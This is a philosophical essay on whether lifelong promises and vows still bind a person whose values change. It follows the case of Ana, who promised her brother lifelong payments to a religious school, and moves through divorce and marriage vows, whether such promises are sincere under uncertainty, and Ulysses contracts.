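Suppose a man swears loyalty to a criminal gang at 18 and builds his whole life around it. If commitments have authority because they make someone who he is, his oath has more authority than most people's marriage vows. G. A. Cohen put this problem to Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real in a sense, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role. She argues that anyone who acts identifies with some general principle, and so values the capacity for reflection that makes this possible, in others as well as in himself. Hinchman rejects the first step of this argument, because he thinks a person can commit herself without identifying with any principle.

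An easier answer is that a man who says "I swore that oath, it was wrong, and I have left" has given his life as much unity as one who stays. Three hundred payments do not make a harmful school any better. Unity requires people to answer for their commitments, which they can do by reforming, though they may also have to make amends.

The more serious difficulty is that Ben's complaint is not about the state of Ana's self. Suppose she had only promised to post a letter for him. Forgetting it would leave her life as unified as ever, but he would still have a grievance. Or suppose she had lied at 25 and never meant to pay. If she had carried out that plan, she would have been more constant than she actually was, but she would have wronged Ben more. Hinchman draws the underlying distinction between commitments people make to others, which they can make insincerely, and those they make to themselves.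 Graves (2020) argues in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that the task of bringing one's commitments into harmony cannot by itself explain obligation in the strong sense.

Velleman brings the other person into the account. Suppose Ana promises to cooperate with someone while secretly planning to cheat him. If she imagines him seeing through the plan, it is pointless, so she must imagine dropping it. But if he sees that she has dropped it, it would work after all, so she has reason to take it up again and can't settle on either. Velleman concludes that she can understand herself stably only by being honest. Hinchman replies that her plan need not make sense to the victim, since it would make sense to an accomplice. Ana at 50 is not deceiving anyone, but the same reply applies, because friends who have left the religion can understand why she stopped even if Ben never does.

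Ricoeur has a stronger answer, because on his account Ben's counting on Ana is part of who she is. Pereira Rodrigues (2023) describes identity in Ricoeur as something people have "with and for others", and asks how anyone could then keep control of her own story. That loss of control is part of what makes the answer stronger, since Ana cannot write Ben out of her story. But if Ben has a claim on Ana because she led him to count on her, Scanlon's theory already explains that claim without any premise about what makes her a self.

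These accounts do make a difference against Parfit, though. His argument treats Ana's weak connection to her younger self as a fact about her, like her height, that might reduce her obligation. If she reasoned her way out of her faith, she largely weakened the connection herself, and she cannot present this to Ben as something that simply happened to her. She can still tell him that the school harms its pupils, which would be a reason to stop even if she had not changed.

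## Lifelong vows and promises to keep a feeling or a value

Ana promised Ben money for the school, and she can send it whatever she believes. Suppose he had instead asked her to promise never to lose her faith. At 25 she might have agreed, but it is hard to see how she could have kept her word once the doctrines stopped seeming true. Belief, love and many values depend partly on what a person discovers and on how other people behave. Ana can decide to go to services or avoid certain books, but she can't decide to believe. Yet people often make lifelong commitments of this kind, most commonly when they marry.

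### Brake's puzzle about divorce

The philosopher Elizabeth Brake pointed out a conflict between three common beliefs in *Is Divorce Promise-Breaking?* (2011) and again in *Minimizing Marriage* (2012):

1. Wedding vows are promises.
2. Breaking a promise is wrong unless the promisee releases the promisor or something morally weightier overrides it.
3. One spouse may generally leave a marriage even if the other wants it to continue.

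Brake's question is about morality, not divorce law. In one of her examples, Ann and Frank marry young and their son dies. Ann comes to see Frank as distant and unsupportive, and after much counselling she leaves him against his will because she sees no other chance of happiness. In another, an imaginary husband of Jane Austen wants children, but Jane believes they would end her writing. He tries many times to change his priorities, then leaves. Brake suspects that most readers will excuse both Ann and Austen's husband.

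Some people would reject the third belief and say that Ann did wrong. Others would say that unhappiness overrides the promise, but Brake thinks this makes promises too weak. If Marcel has promised Albertine a yacht, he still owes it to her even if he finds that the price will keep him from seeing Venice and decides that yachts are frivolous. A promise to stay married should be at least as hard to escape.

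Brake rejects the view that the marriage promise lasts only as long as love does, because couples say "for better, for worse" to rule this out. Dan Moller suggests that a promise may dissolve when one of the promisor's fundamental assumptions turns out to be false, and a couple's belief that their love will last might be such an assumption. Brake answers that a seller who promises someone a painting for $100, knowing there is a 40 per cent chance that it is a Picasso, must still sell it for $100 if it is one. People who marry in the United States know that they face roughly the same chance of divorce. Brake therefore concludes that wedding vows, so far as they concern love, are not promises.

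### Whether anyone can promise to love

Brake's argument has two premises, that nobody can promise what she cannot do and that nobody can command her own love. If Brake offers to take a visitor to an old blues bar that, unknown to her, has already been demolished, she has tried to make a promise and failed. People can promise to meet for lunch because they can usually get there, even though a flood might stop them. She compares love to the weather, since nobody can promise blue skies without a weather machine. Moonlit walks may influence love, but they do not reliably produce it. Love also depends on the other person, who may prove reckless or lose his sense of fun.

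If Brake is right, Ann broke no promise when she stopped loving Frank. By the same reasoning, Ana could not have promised Ben lifelong faith. Parfit would say such a promise weakened as Ana changed, but on Brake's view it would have been void from the start.

Brake also argues that a failure rate of 40 to 50 per cent is high enough to make a promise invalid. But people can have control over something they are likely to fail at. Many people who give up smoking start again, though they could have refused each cigarette. Iddo Landau, another philosopher of marriage, points out that the overall divorce rate includes people who marry very young or hardly know each other, so many couples can expect to do better.

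A more serious difficulty is that divorce is an act. Ann could have stayed with Frank without loving him, just as Ana could pay the school without believing. Brake notes that people can divorce and go on loving each other. So even if nobody can promise love, "till death do us part" might still be a promise to stay. In her 2011 article, she says that differing ideas of marriage and the central place of emotion in a spouse's role complicate vows to take on that role. That is a fair point about being a good husband or wife, but living in the same house and not filing for divorce seem as easy to promise as most things.

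### Promising conduct instead

Some of Brake's critics think couples promise conduct that expresses or protects love. Landau suggests they promise "love-sustaining acts". Landers (2021), in *Til Death (or Divorce) Do Us Part*, argues that love itself involves acts of care and respect that people can promise, such as attending to a partner's needs and apologising after a quarrel. Nietzsche thought that someone who promises to love forever can promise only the actions of love, which he may one day perform from other motives.

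Brake replies that nobody can promise something without intending to. So a groom who thinks he is promising to love his wife has not promised to work on the relationship. She also quotes Sartre's question about who would be satisfied to hear "I love you because I have freely engaged myself to you". Landers answers that serious couples already have care and effort in mind. This seems true of many couples, and the traditional vows include "cherish", which is at least partly something people do. But Brake is right that few people would be content with conduct alone.

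The philosopher Susan Mendus says that a wedding vow expresses an intention to love, and that people should judge it by how sincere and firm that intention was at the time. On this account, Ann did Frank no wrong by falling out of love if she meant what she said. But this leaves Frank with little to rely on, since someone who sincerely states an intention is not obliged to carry it out.

A promise to cultivate an attitude gives the promisee more. Ana could have promised Ben that she would go to services every week and bring her doubts to him before giving up. If she had done this for twenty years and lost her faith anyway, Ben would have had no complaint. But such a promise is hard to interpret once the attitude has gone. If Ana is convinced that the doctrines are false, going to services may no longer count as cultivating faith.

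### Vows without exceptions

Alida Liberman thinks a wedding pledge contains both a promise to the spouse and a private vow. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, she illustrates the difference with Alma, a doctoral student tempted to quit. If Alma and her friend Bart have promised each other to stay until they have taken their exams, she wrongs him by leaving. If she has only vowed privately to stay, she wrongs nobody by leaving, though others may call her weak-willed.

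Liberman defines a vow as a resolution without excuses. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month may accept a glass of champagne if refusing would deeply offend a friend's mother, but someone who has vowed not to drink may not. Ruling out excuses makes vows useful against temptation but also risky. For example, Christina, a young Southern Baptist, vows to remain abstinent until marriage. Years later, after careful study of the sociology of religion, she decides that the prohibition was a way of controlling women and becomes an Episcopalian. It is hard to see how committing herself without exception could have been rational when she might reasonably come to reject the values behind the vow.

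Liberman answers that a rational vow binds without exception only while the person keeps a certain role or identity. Christina's has this form:

Christina remains a Southern Baptist → she is obligated to abstain

Someone who has taken a vow as part of a role can keep it, break it, or leave the role, in which case the vow no longer applies to her. Liberman compares this to a law against cycling on the pavement, which a cyclist can escape by moving into the road. Similarly, a public official who can't bring herself to enforce a new law should resign rather than stay in office and refuse to enforce it. Leaving a role may be wrong for other reasons, so some vows are harder to escape than others.

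This account fits oaths of office better than it fits Christina's vow. As a teenager she probably thought premarital sex was wrong for everyone, not only for Southern Baptists. Liberman allows that her vow may therefore have been unconditional, but says that if so, it was irrational, because it let "the dead hand of your own past" constrain her. On this view, the most wholehearted vows, made by people who can't imagine changing their minds, are irrational.

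Liberman also considers Harvey, a devout Christian who is moving from a small town to a big city. He vows to read the Bible daily and attend church weekly even if he loses his faith, hoping that the routine will prevent or reverse the loss. Liberman thinks this vow is irrational as a vow, but that making it may still be the best thing to do if it works and losing the faith would really be bad. Harvey and an unbelieving later self would disagree about whether the loss was bad, so the vow can't settle their dispute.

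Religious institutions have their own ways of releasing people from vows. Thomas Aquinas defined a vow as a promise to God, which suggests that only God can release the person who made it. But in Catholic canon law, a church authority can grant a dispensation from a private vow for a just cause, if this does not harm a right somebody else has acquired. The vow can also be commuted, meaning that another good work replaces the one vowed. A woman too ill to make a pilgrimage might give money to the poor instead. Dispensation has an advantage over Liberman's exit by role, since someone other than the person seeking release judges the reasons. Its weakness is that a person who has lost her faith may no longer see why she needs the Church's permission.

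### What Ann still owes Frank

Liberman's *For Better or for Worse* applies the idea of a role to marriage. Spouses vow to be faithful and supportive for as long as they are married, so a divorced man who takes a lover is not an adulterer. Liberman concludes that a vow to remain married until death, without exceptions, is irrational, though it may be the only way for some people to commit themselves fully.

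Divorce takes Ann out of the role, but she also made a promise to Frank. Liberman disputes Brake's claim that ordinary unhappiness cannot override a promise. She thinks that an actor who has promised to buy her roommate some bread may go to the audition of a lifetime instead, because a strong career reason can outweigh a minor promise even if it is not a moral reason. Overriding a marriage promise takes a much stronger reason, so Marcel may not leave Albertine to see Venice. But if buying the yacht would take away his chance to become a parent, Liberman thinks that he may keep his money, and that Ann and Mr Austen have reasons of similar weight.

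This is a better solution to the puzzle than Brake's, because it lets Ann leave while still treating Frank as someone she made a promise to. But it makes whether she may leave depend on how bad the marriage was. Couples promise to stay together "for worse", and Liberman accepts that illness, money troubles and the normal ups and downs of married life are no excuse for leaving.

### Whether divorce changes the person who vowed

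Some philosophers argue that a traumatic divorce can partly release a person from her marriage vow by transforming her, even if neither spouse was at fault. The divorce may be so disorienting that she feels part of herself has died. She can then remarry and sincerely make a second unconditional vow, without treating the first as a mistake or a formality.

Frank could object that this change came too late to justify Ann's decision. If the divorce transformed her, she had not yet changed when she decided to leave, and by leaving she caused the change that is supposed to free her. The argument also implies that the more the divorce distressed Ann, the less her vow bound her, so she would have been more bound had she left calmly. Frank also never released her from the vow, and he had relied on the woman he married, however she later changed.

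The argument works much better for Frank. He also vowed to stay until death, but he did not choose the divorce, and it may have changed him at least as much as it changed Ann. The argument explains how he could remarry without betraying his first vow, and he wrongs nobody by remarrying, since Ann has already left.

The word "partly" also leaves room for Ann to owe Frank something. Healey (2023), in *Breaking Up and the Value of Commitment*, explains such remaining duties without appealing to transformation. In his example, Jamie tells Fred that she is ending their relationship of fifteen years. If she had promised to collect him from the airport, announcing that she no longer intended to go would not cancel the promise. Healey thinks breaking up is different, because each partner has the power to change what they owe each other by declaring the relationship over. Some duties then end, and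 others persist for a time while the couple disentangle their lives. On this view, Ann would owe Frank some care and consideration during that period, however much or little she had changed.

### Whether a lifelong commitment is worth making

In *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, Gheaus asks what commitment adds to a marriage. She understands commitment as an intention to carry on even when circumstances would otherwise make it rational to stop. This is useful for long projects such as learning German, which people tend to abandon when the work becomes frustrating. But it closes off other possibilities, and it is worth no more than what it protects. If one spouse abuses the other, their commitment does not count in the marriage's favour.

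Gheaus thinks lasting love would keep people from leaving for a more attractive partner better than commitment does, because they do not regard the person they love as replaceable. Her example is Maggie and Ralph in the television series *The Thorn Birds*, who love each other all their lives without any commitment, although Ralph is a Catholic priest and Maggie marries someone else. They never share a household or raise children together, and Gheaus concedes that couples who do these things usually need commitment. She doubts only that commitment is a good way to preserve romantic love, which she thinks people rightly want to be spontaneous.

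Landau's defence of marriage vows partly answers this. He observes that people who love each other strongly still neglect each other through laziness, distraction or pressure at work, so a vow can help a couple even while they are still in love. Cheryl Mendelson, a philosopher and lawyer, makes a larger claim in *Vows* (2024), excerpted in the University of Rochester's *Take a vow*. Sceptics say that nobody can promise that an unknown future self will love a future stranger. Mendelson replies that most people who marry in their mid-twenties or later will say, decades on, that their spouse is still the same person. She argues that adults have a good deal of control over who they become, and that making a vow before witnesses helps to change them.

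Her first argument relies on the testimony of couples who stayed together, which is weak evidence about couples who did not. Ann might well have described Frank as a stranger. Mendelson also notes that most people who marry between their mid-twenties and early thirties do not divorce, but some of them may have stayed for the children or the house. The claim about control is more plausible, though it has limits. A couple can decide to keep talking to each other, but Ann did not decide how she and Frank would grieve for their son.

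Gheaus questions whether people should make lifelong commitments, but her doubts do not cancel a commitment that somebody has already accepted. They lead her to favour legal temporary marriage, which would let couples commit for a limited period. A couple who renewed their marriage every ten years would avoid most of the difficulty that Parfit sees in lifelong promises. But a spouse who gave up a career to raise the children would depend most on the other's promise in the eleventh year, after the first term had ended.

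## Whether a promise can be sincere when its maker expects to change

In the story so far, Ana promised Ben the money without seriously imagining that she could lose her faith. Suppose instead that several of her devout cousins have already left the religion. At 25 she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she will still believe at 65, and she expects to stop paying if she loses her faith. She tells Ben none of this and promises him the money for life. It is unclear whether she is lying, being reckless, or doing nothing wrong.

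### Intending and believing

Philosophers usually hold that a promise is sincere if the speaker intends to do what she promises. Marušić (2012) argues in *Belief and Difficult Action* that she must also believe she will do it. "I promise to pay" makes the same promise as "I will pay, I promise", which contains the statement "I will pay", and nobody can sincerely say that without believing it. Fair confidence isn't enough, since someone who knows that a friend's train has a 66 per cent chance of being on time can't sincerely say that it will be on time. Ana's 40 per cent is lower still, so by this argument she can't sincerely promise.

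Marsili's *Lying by promising* sets a weaker standard for sincerity. Under this standard, a promise is insincere, and therefore a lie, only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that she will not. The definition correctly predicted ordinary speakers' judgements in the cases Marsili tested. Ana thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will stop paying, but if 66 per cent is too little for an outright belief, so is 60. She therefore believes neither that she will pay for life nor that she won't. Her promise is insincere by Marušić's standard, but by Marsili's she is not lying, provided she really intends to pay for life.

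She may still be reckless. Ben will take her word to mean that the odds are much better than two in five, and he may sign for the roof loan because of it.

### Deciding and predicting

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić argues that when something is up to a person, she should settle whether she will do it by asking whether it is worth doing, not by predicting her own behaviour from statistics. If she has good enough reasons to commit herself, she may believe that she will succeed, even though an observer such as her doctor should doubt it. He therefore does not conclude that people should avoid promises they may well fail to keep, a rule that would forbid most wedding vows.

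In the interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marshall gives the example of a marathon runner. She has an 80 per cent chance of winning a starting place in a lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 per cent chance of running the race. She can't decide to win the lottery, so her plan has to be conditional on winning it. But running is up to her, and it would be absurd to decide to run on condition that she runs. She should treat the 20 per cent chance that she won't run if she gets a place as a measure of how hard the race will be, and train accordingly.

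Marušić counts something as "up to us" if we would fail at it only by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School is not up to an applicant, because she may do her best and still lose out to others. Giving up smoking is up to the smoker, however likely he is to relapse.

Ana's 40 per cent mixes uncertainty about her faith, which she can't settle by deciding, with uncertainty about her payments, which she can. Marušić says that practical reasons can't make it rational to believe in God, because whether God exists is not up to anyone, so Ana can't simply decide that she will still be a believer at 65. But she can decide to pay at any age, whether or not she still believes. On this view, she can sincerely promise lifelong payments if she decides now that she will pay with or without her faith. If she secretly plans to stop paying when she loses her faith, she intends something narrower than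 what she tells Ben, and her promise is insincere by Marsili's definition too.

The objection is that the values that will govern Ana's later decisions are not up to her. Marušić's smoker lights up although he had seen that it was rational not to, and he may well still see it. Ana at 50, by contrast, would stop paying because she thought stopping was right. By Marušić's own principle, she should settle what to do by her practical reasons at 50, not by consulting a decision from twenty-five years before. Her promise to Ben is one of those reasons, perhaps a weighty one, but the younger Ana can only predict how much weight she will give it at 50.

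In Marušić's most extreme example, Christ foretells that Saint Peter will deny him three times. Marušić thinks Peter is right to persist in his intention and not believe the prediction, though he admits that some readers will find this absurd. His view is easier to accept because Peter would fail for lack of courage. If Christ had foretold that Peter would come to think him a false prophet, Peter's resolve never to deny him would seem much odder, because he would be resolving to go on professing what he no longer believed.

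Marušić concedes that his view requires people to forgo some self-knowledge, because Ana should not conclude that she will probably stop. He thinks that Ben may trust her word instead of calculating the odds, if she is trustworthy. Brothers and sisters usually do treat each other this way, but it is poor advice for a man about to borrow money. *The Promising Puzzle* is stricter, holding that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic. It adds that the evidence often does support a person's belief that she will succeed where many others have failed.

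### Weakness and change

Liberman, in a paper on promises made under uncertainty, sets four conditions for a permissible promise:

- The promise must serve a morally permissible end.
- It must not be deceptive.
- The promisor must make it in good faith.
- She must have a realistic view of herself.

Liberman's main example is the campaign promise. A candidate who promises a new hospital may be unsure whether the legislature will fund it. This external uncertainty does not rule out promising. She may also suspect that she will give in once donors complain. Liberman thinks this internal doubt makes the promise either unrealistic or made in bad faith.

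An expected change of values fits neither description well. Nothing outside Ana would stop her from paying, so her uncertainty is not external in the way that uncertainty about a hostile legislature is. But she doesn't doubt her strength, and if she came to think that the school did harm, stopping might take more strength than carrying on. The cause of the change doesn't help much in classifying it. Brainwashing by captors looks external and persuasion by a book looks internal, but in both cases the money stops because Ana no longer wants to send it.

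In judging good faith, an expected change of mind counts as an internal doubt, because it concerns whether the person will keep trying. A candidate facing a hostile legislature can promise a hospital wholeheartedly because she will keep pushing for it whatever happens. Ana, as she has described herself, would not keep trying. If she resolves to pay even as an unbeliever, she meets this condition, and the remaining question is whether she is strong enough to do it. She may overestimate her strength, but she now intends to do what she promises.

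### Intending what one expects to reject

Someone who expects to change may be unable to intend to keep her promise. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She needn't drink it to be paid, because the money would arrive by morning. But she knows that by the afternoon she will have either received the money or missed it, and will have no reason left to drink. So she seems unable to intend at midnight to drink it, however much she wants the million. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because they would benefit from having it, and that they need reasons for the act itself.

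Ana at 25 also gains from intending to pay, since a sincere promise would comfort her brother and express her devotion. She too expects to see little point in paying when the time comes. However, the billionaire's rules exclude side arrangements that would give a person a new reason to drink, and a promise is such an arrangement. If the drinker had promised a friend to drink the toxin, she would have a reason to drink it that afternoon. Likewise, Ana can expect to have a reason to pay at 50, because she will owe it to Ben.

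This works only if she expects the promise to go on mattering to her. If she keeps her word mainly because she thinks God commands it, she would lose that reason if she lost her faith. Accepting Parfit's view would cause a similar problem. A young Ana who accepted the proportional rule, and foresaw how far she would change, would expect to be justified in stopping at 50, so she could hardly intend to go on and could not sincerely make a lifelong promise.

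### Forecasting one's later values

So far Ana has known her exact chance of changing, which few people do. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences make this kind of foresight impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes these experiences as teaching a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also changing her core preferences and goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, and other philosophers have added religious conversion. If losing a religion is similar, Ana can't work out at 25 how the payments will feel to her as an unbeliever, because she would have to imagine them with preferences she doesn't yet have.

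Some critics reply that people can learn a good deal beforehand from similar experiences or imagination. Ana could talk to her cousins. Paul answers the point about similar experiences by saying that anyone whose experience was similar enough has already been through the transformation. Ben needs to know whether the money will come, and Ana can estimate that from how former believers behave, without knowing what unbelief is like. Paul's argument bears more on whether Ana understands the burden she is taking on.

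The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that a person doesn't know that a probability applies to her unless she can rule out belonging to a group with different odds. Suppose that 40 per cent of devout 25-year-olds still believe at 65, but only 10 per cent of those who move to a big city do. If Ana doesn't know whether she will move, then on Moss's view she doesn't know that her own chance is 40 per cent. To be honest with Ben, she might have to tell him that she can't give a figure.

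Paul thinks that someone facing a transformative choice can still choose rationally if she wants to discover who she will become. This is a poor basis for a promise, because Ben would lose out if Ana discovered that she no longer wanted to pay. *Choosing to be changed* gives better guidance by recommending that people act from the values, roles and commitments that already make up their identity, and give reasons that those affected could accept. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town, who can't know what working in a Syrian hospital would be like but knows that she values helping people in need. Similarly, Ana might promise the money as Ben's sister and not only as a believer. She will still be his sister if she loses her religion, so she can expect to keep at least one of her reasons for paying.

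### Promising less

D'Cruz (2015), in *Promising to Try*, argues that responsible people who see a significant chance of failure typically withdraw the outright promise and promise only to try. Marušić objects that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" sounds insincere, because it suggests that something other than the speaker could prevent the speaker from being faithful. In Ana's case, Marušić is right about the payments and D'Cruz is right about her faith. "I'll try to keep paying" would be evasive, since only she could stop the payments, but "I'll try to keep my faith" is about as much as anyone could honestly say.

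To compare the other ways of handling her doubt, suppose that Ana's tenth is $3,000 a year until she retires at 65, or $120,000 over forty years, ignoring interest and pay rises. Suppose also that she stops giving when she loses her faith, and that the risk of losing it is the same every year. If she has a 40 per cent chance of keeping it for forty years, that risk is about 2.3 per cent a year. Ben wants to borrow $30,000 for the school roof, which equals ten years of her payments. The table assumes that Ana honours any notice period or lump sum she agrees to.

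| What Ana offers | Average total paid | Least Ben can be sure of | Chance of at least $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifelong promise, with or without disclosure | $78,000 | Nothing | 80% |
| Payment while she believes, plus two years' notice | $81,000 | $6,000 | 83% |
| A ten-year promise | $27,000 | Nothing | 80% |
| A lifelong promise, with $15,000 to Ben if she stops | $87,000 | $15,000 | 89% |
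| $30,000 handed to a trustee now | $30,000 | $30,000 | 100% |

Disclosure lets Ben decide with the same information as Ana, though the financial risk of borrowing stays the same. He might still borrow, knowing there is a one-in-five chance that he will have to find part of the sum himself. On Scanlon's theory, her warning may reduce what she owes him. On a normative-power theory, it does not if he accepts the promise after hearing it.

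**A stated exit condition** makes the promise match what Ana intends. Marušić thinks conditional promises face a dilemma. In an example quoted in *Promising to Try*, someone promises to wait for a person she loves. If she adds "unless I hear that you have died", she still has to resist temptation, and so still promises against the evidence. If she adds "unless I meet someone else", she has hardly committed herself. But this dilemma concerns temptation, and an exit for lost faith largely avoids it. Ana could not stop just because she wanted a new kitchen, so she has made a real commitment, and the promise now allows for the most likely reason she would stop. The drawback is that Ben can't see whether she still believes. A notice period helps, because Ana would gain less by falsely claiming to have lost her faith.

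A shorter term would not make Ben any more likely to receive the first ten payments, which he needs for his roof. It would make Ana's promise more believable, but he would lose whatever she would have owed him later. If sincerity required her to be 95 per cent sure of keeping her promise, she could promise for only a little over two years.

Compensation gives the highest average and also fits the toxin puzzle. Ana at 50 might refuse to send another dollar to the school but see good reason to help her brother repay a loan he took out because of her. So at 25 she can intend to pay the $15,000 more confidently than she can intend to pay the school for life.

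Handing the money to a trustee removes the doubt about her later values because her later self has nothing left to do. But few 25-year-olds have $30,000 to hand over, and that is only a quarter of what she wanted to give. To secure the other $90,000, the trustee would have to keep taking a tenth of her salary after she told him to stop, and it is much less clear that anyone should agree to do that.

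## Ulysses contracts: when an earlier decision may override a later one

If Ana's trustee kept taking a tenth of her salary after she told him to stop, he would be carrying out a Ulysses contract. People often bind themselves in smaller ways that trouble no one. A man puts his alarm clock across the room so that he has to get out of bed to silence it. The Roman philosopher Seneca mentions people who got rash when drunk and told their servants to take them home from parties, and others who had lost control of themselves in an earlier illness and ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill. Economists took up this kind of self-binding in the 1950s and called it precommitment. Their work helps explain why Seneca's servants had an easier job than Ana's trustee would have.

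### Preferences that reverse and come back

Suppose a woman can have something worth 6 to her on Tuesday or something worth 10 on Wednesday, and she values any reward she can't have immediately at half its worth. On Monday she values the two rewards at 3 and 5, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On Tuesday the smaller reward is immediate, so she values it at 6 and the larger one still at 5, and she takes the smaller. By Wednesday the temptation has passed, and she wishes she had kept to Monday's plan.

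Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If she halved a reward's value for every day she had to wait, she would count the two rewards as 3 and 2.5 on Monday and as 6 and 5 on Tuesday, so she would want the smaller one on both days. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the mid-1950s that people can generally rely on themselves to follow their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Someone who discounts in another way, and knows it, can choose the best plan she will actually follow or restrict her later choices. For the woman in the example, a forfeit of a little more than 2, due on Wednesday if she took the smaller reward, would be enough to make her wait. On Tuesday she would count the forfeit at half, so taking the 6 would leave her with slightly less than the 5 she could get by waiting. Jon Elster, the Norwegian theorist who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens*,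 described this as imperfect rationality, in which a person who knows she is weak can still deal sensibly with her weakness.

Not every change of preference calls for binding. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film usually asks for a hotel room with a television. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1982) was interested in the traveller who knows the same thing and asks for a room without one. Schelling says a person usually manages her changing wants as a parent divides treats among children. In the troublesome case, no one manages them, and one self after another takes command, each with strong views about what the others do. He claims only that people act as if they had two selves, not that they really do.

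His main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith brings a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to do it. He is fully conscious and knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone. They burn him anyway, and when the story resumes he shows no sign of resenting it.

Schelling then asks about the people who are supposed to enforce the earlier decision: "how do we decide which side we are on?" If a friend has promised to act against someone's later wishes, and that person later releases him from the promise, must he still keep it, and is he even allowed to? Schelling thinks that in easy cases people feel bound to the earlier self. For example, a man who asks his friends not to let him insult his employer when drunk will want an explanation in the morning if they let him.

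Ana will never ask for such an explanation. The woman who took the 6 on Tuesday regrets it on Wednesday, and Ahab is presumably glad to be alive, so both the tempted person and the terrified one return to their earlier view. Ana's change of mind does not depend on how soon a payment is due. At 50 she objects to the payment due today, the one due next year and the one due when she is 70. She may never return to her earlier view, however long the trustee waits.

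The later verdict is useful evidence, but it can't be the whole justification. It can go against the earlier self. Schelling notes that people who bound themselves to piano practice or daily exercise might find it a bore and regret it. Someone else can also manipulate the verdict. If the trustee slipped Ana a drug that restored her faith, she would thank him for continuing the payments, but he would still have wronged her. Schelling also warns of bias on this subject, since he writes only when he is awake and the self that would rather stay in bed goes unrepresented.

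### Why the earlier decision might prevail

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc describes asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

One answer is that Ulysses at the mast has lost the capacity to decide. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences. If Ulysses lacks it, the crew should ignore his shouts and follow the last instruction he was competent to give. This answer doesn't cover Ahab, who fully understood his situation, or a patient who wants others to step in early, while she can still reason.

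Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care*, reply that competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than she was when she signed the contract. That seems true of someone whose illness is coming on. But the earlier self is not always the more competent one. Ana at 50 has twenty-five more years of experience than she had at 25, and she may well be the better judge of a school.

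Philosophers call it strong paternalism to override a competent patient's refusal for her own good, and many consider it unjustifiable. Spellecy (2003), in *Reviving Ulysses contracts*, answers that a Ulysses contract is part of the patient's own planning for her future, so enforcing it need not impose someone else's judgement on her. This is a fair reply if she still has the plan and is temporarily unable to follow it, but it fails if she has dropped the plan because she no longer believes in it.

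Van Willigenburg and Delaere (2005), in *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts*, think the usual defence of these contracts rests on the wrong idea of autonomy. Defenders tend to treat autonomy as sovereignty, meaning that a person governs herself. But a sovereign who can make a decision can normally unmake it, so sovereignty gives a patient's later refusal of treatment as good a claim as her earlier decision to sign. They propose that a Ulysses contract protects authenticity rather than self-control. It lets a person's deepest concerns, the ones that make her who she is, continue to guide what happens to her while illness prevents her from acting on them.

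In *Practical Identity*, a dissertation that builds on Schechtman's narrative view, Delaere identifies a problem with describing the ill patient as someone else. If the patient were a different person from the signer, the contract could not be an exercise of the signer's autonomy, because nobody exercises autonomy by giving orders about another person's body. Delaere thinks a narrative account avoids this problem for recurrent psychosis but not for severe Alzheimer's disease.

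Authenticity works well as a test in cases of illness, but it is risky to let relatives apply it. Ben could say that his sister's faith was her deepest concern and that her unbelief is a distortion of who she is. Ana could answer that her parents gave her the faith and that she reached her unbelief by herself.

### Franklin-Hall's criterion

Andrew Franklin-Hall's *Binding the Self* (2023) offers a test that would settle this argument in Ana's favour. He argues that a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only insofar as her earlier decision expresses, better than her later one, the values that "remain attributable to her" at the later time.

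The earlier decision therefore has authority because of how well it fits the values she still has when the time comes, not because it was made first.

Suppose that Nora, who has bipolar disorder, is careful with money and close to her children. In manic episodes she has emptied the family's savings and refused all treatment. While well, she asks her psychiatrist to admit her the next time she starts spending wildly, even if she objects then. During an episode she still loves her children, and she has not decided on reflection that their security does not matter. Her signed request expresses her values better than her refusal does, so it should prevail. The answer could be different for someone who, when well, looks back on her manic periods as some of the best of her life.

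Suppose a smoker asks a friend to keep his cigarettes from him, then begs for one. If he still wants to quit while he begs, the friend may keep the packet. If he has thought it over and decided that he prefers smoking to a few extra years of life, the friend may not, because the earlier request no longer expresses anything he cares about. The anthropologist Kirsten Bell (2015), in *Thwarting the diseased will*, criticises Ulysses contracts in addiction treatment because they presuppose a split between a rational present self and an irrational future one. Franklin-Hall's criterion does not need that split, since it is about what one person values at the time of the craving. But the result depends on who applies the criterion, and a clinic that regards every wish for the drug as a symptom would find every contract valid.

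Ana's arrangement with the trustee fails the test. By 50 she no longer has the religious values it expressed, just as the middle-aged Russian in Parfit's story no longer has the ideals behind his arrangement. She still values her brother and keeping her word. Those values might give her reason to pay Ben something towards his roof loan, but she is competent to decide that herself, and what she says at 50 probably expresses them better than a document she signed at 25.

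The contract is still needed even if the criterion depends on Nora's present values. Knowing what someone values does not entitle others to act on it by force, so a neighbour who knew Nora's values may not lock her up without asking. Franklin-Hall's test limits Nora's authority to bind herself. She must still use that authority, by making the agreement, before her psychiatrist may rely on it.

The criterion also leaves out what people owe each other. If Ana had borrowed money from Ben and arranged for the trustee to repay it out of her salary, Ben would not have to show that repayment expressed her current values. So it matters whose interests the trustee is protecting. If Ana set up the payments only to hold herself to her ideals, the payments lose their authority once she no longer holds those ideals. But if they secure something she owes her brother, it again matters whether her promise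 still binds her and whether he will release her.

### Whether divided selves owe each other justice

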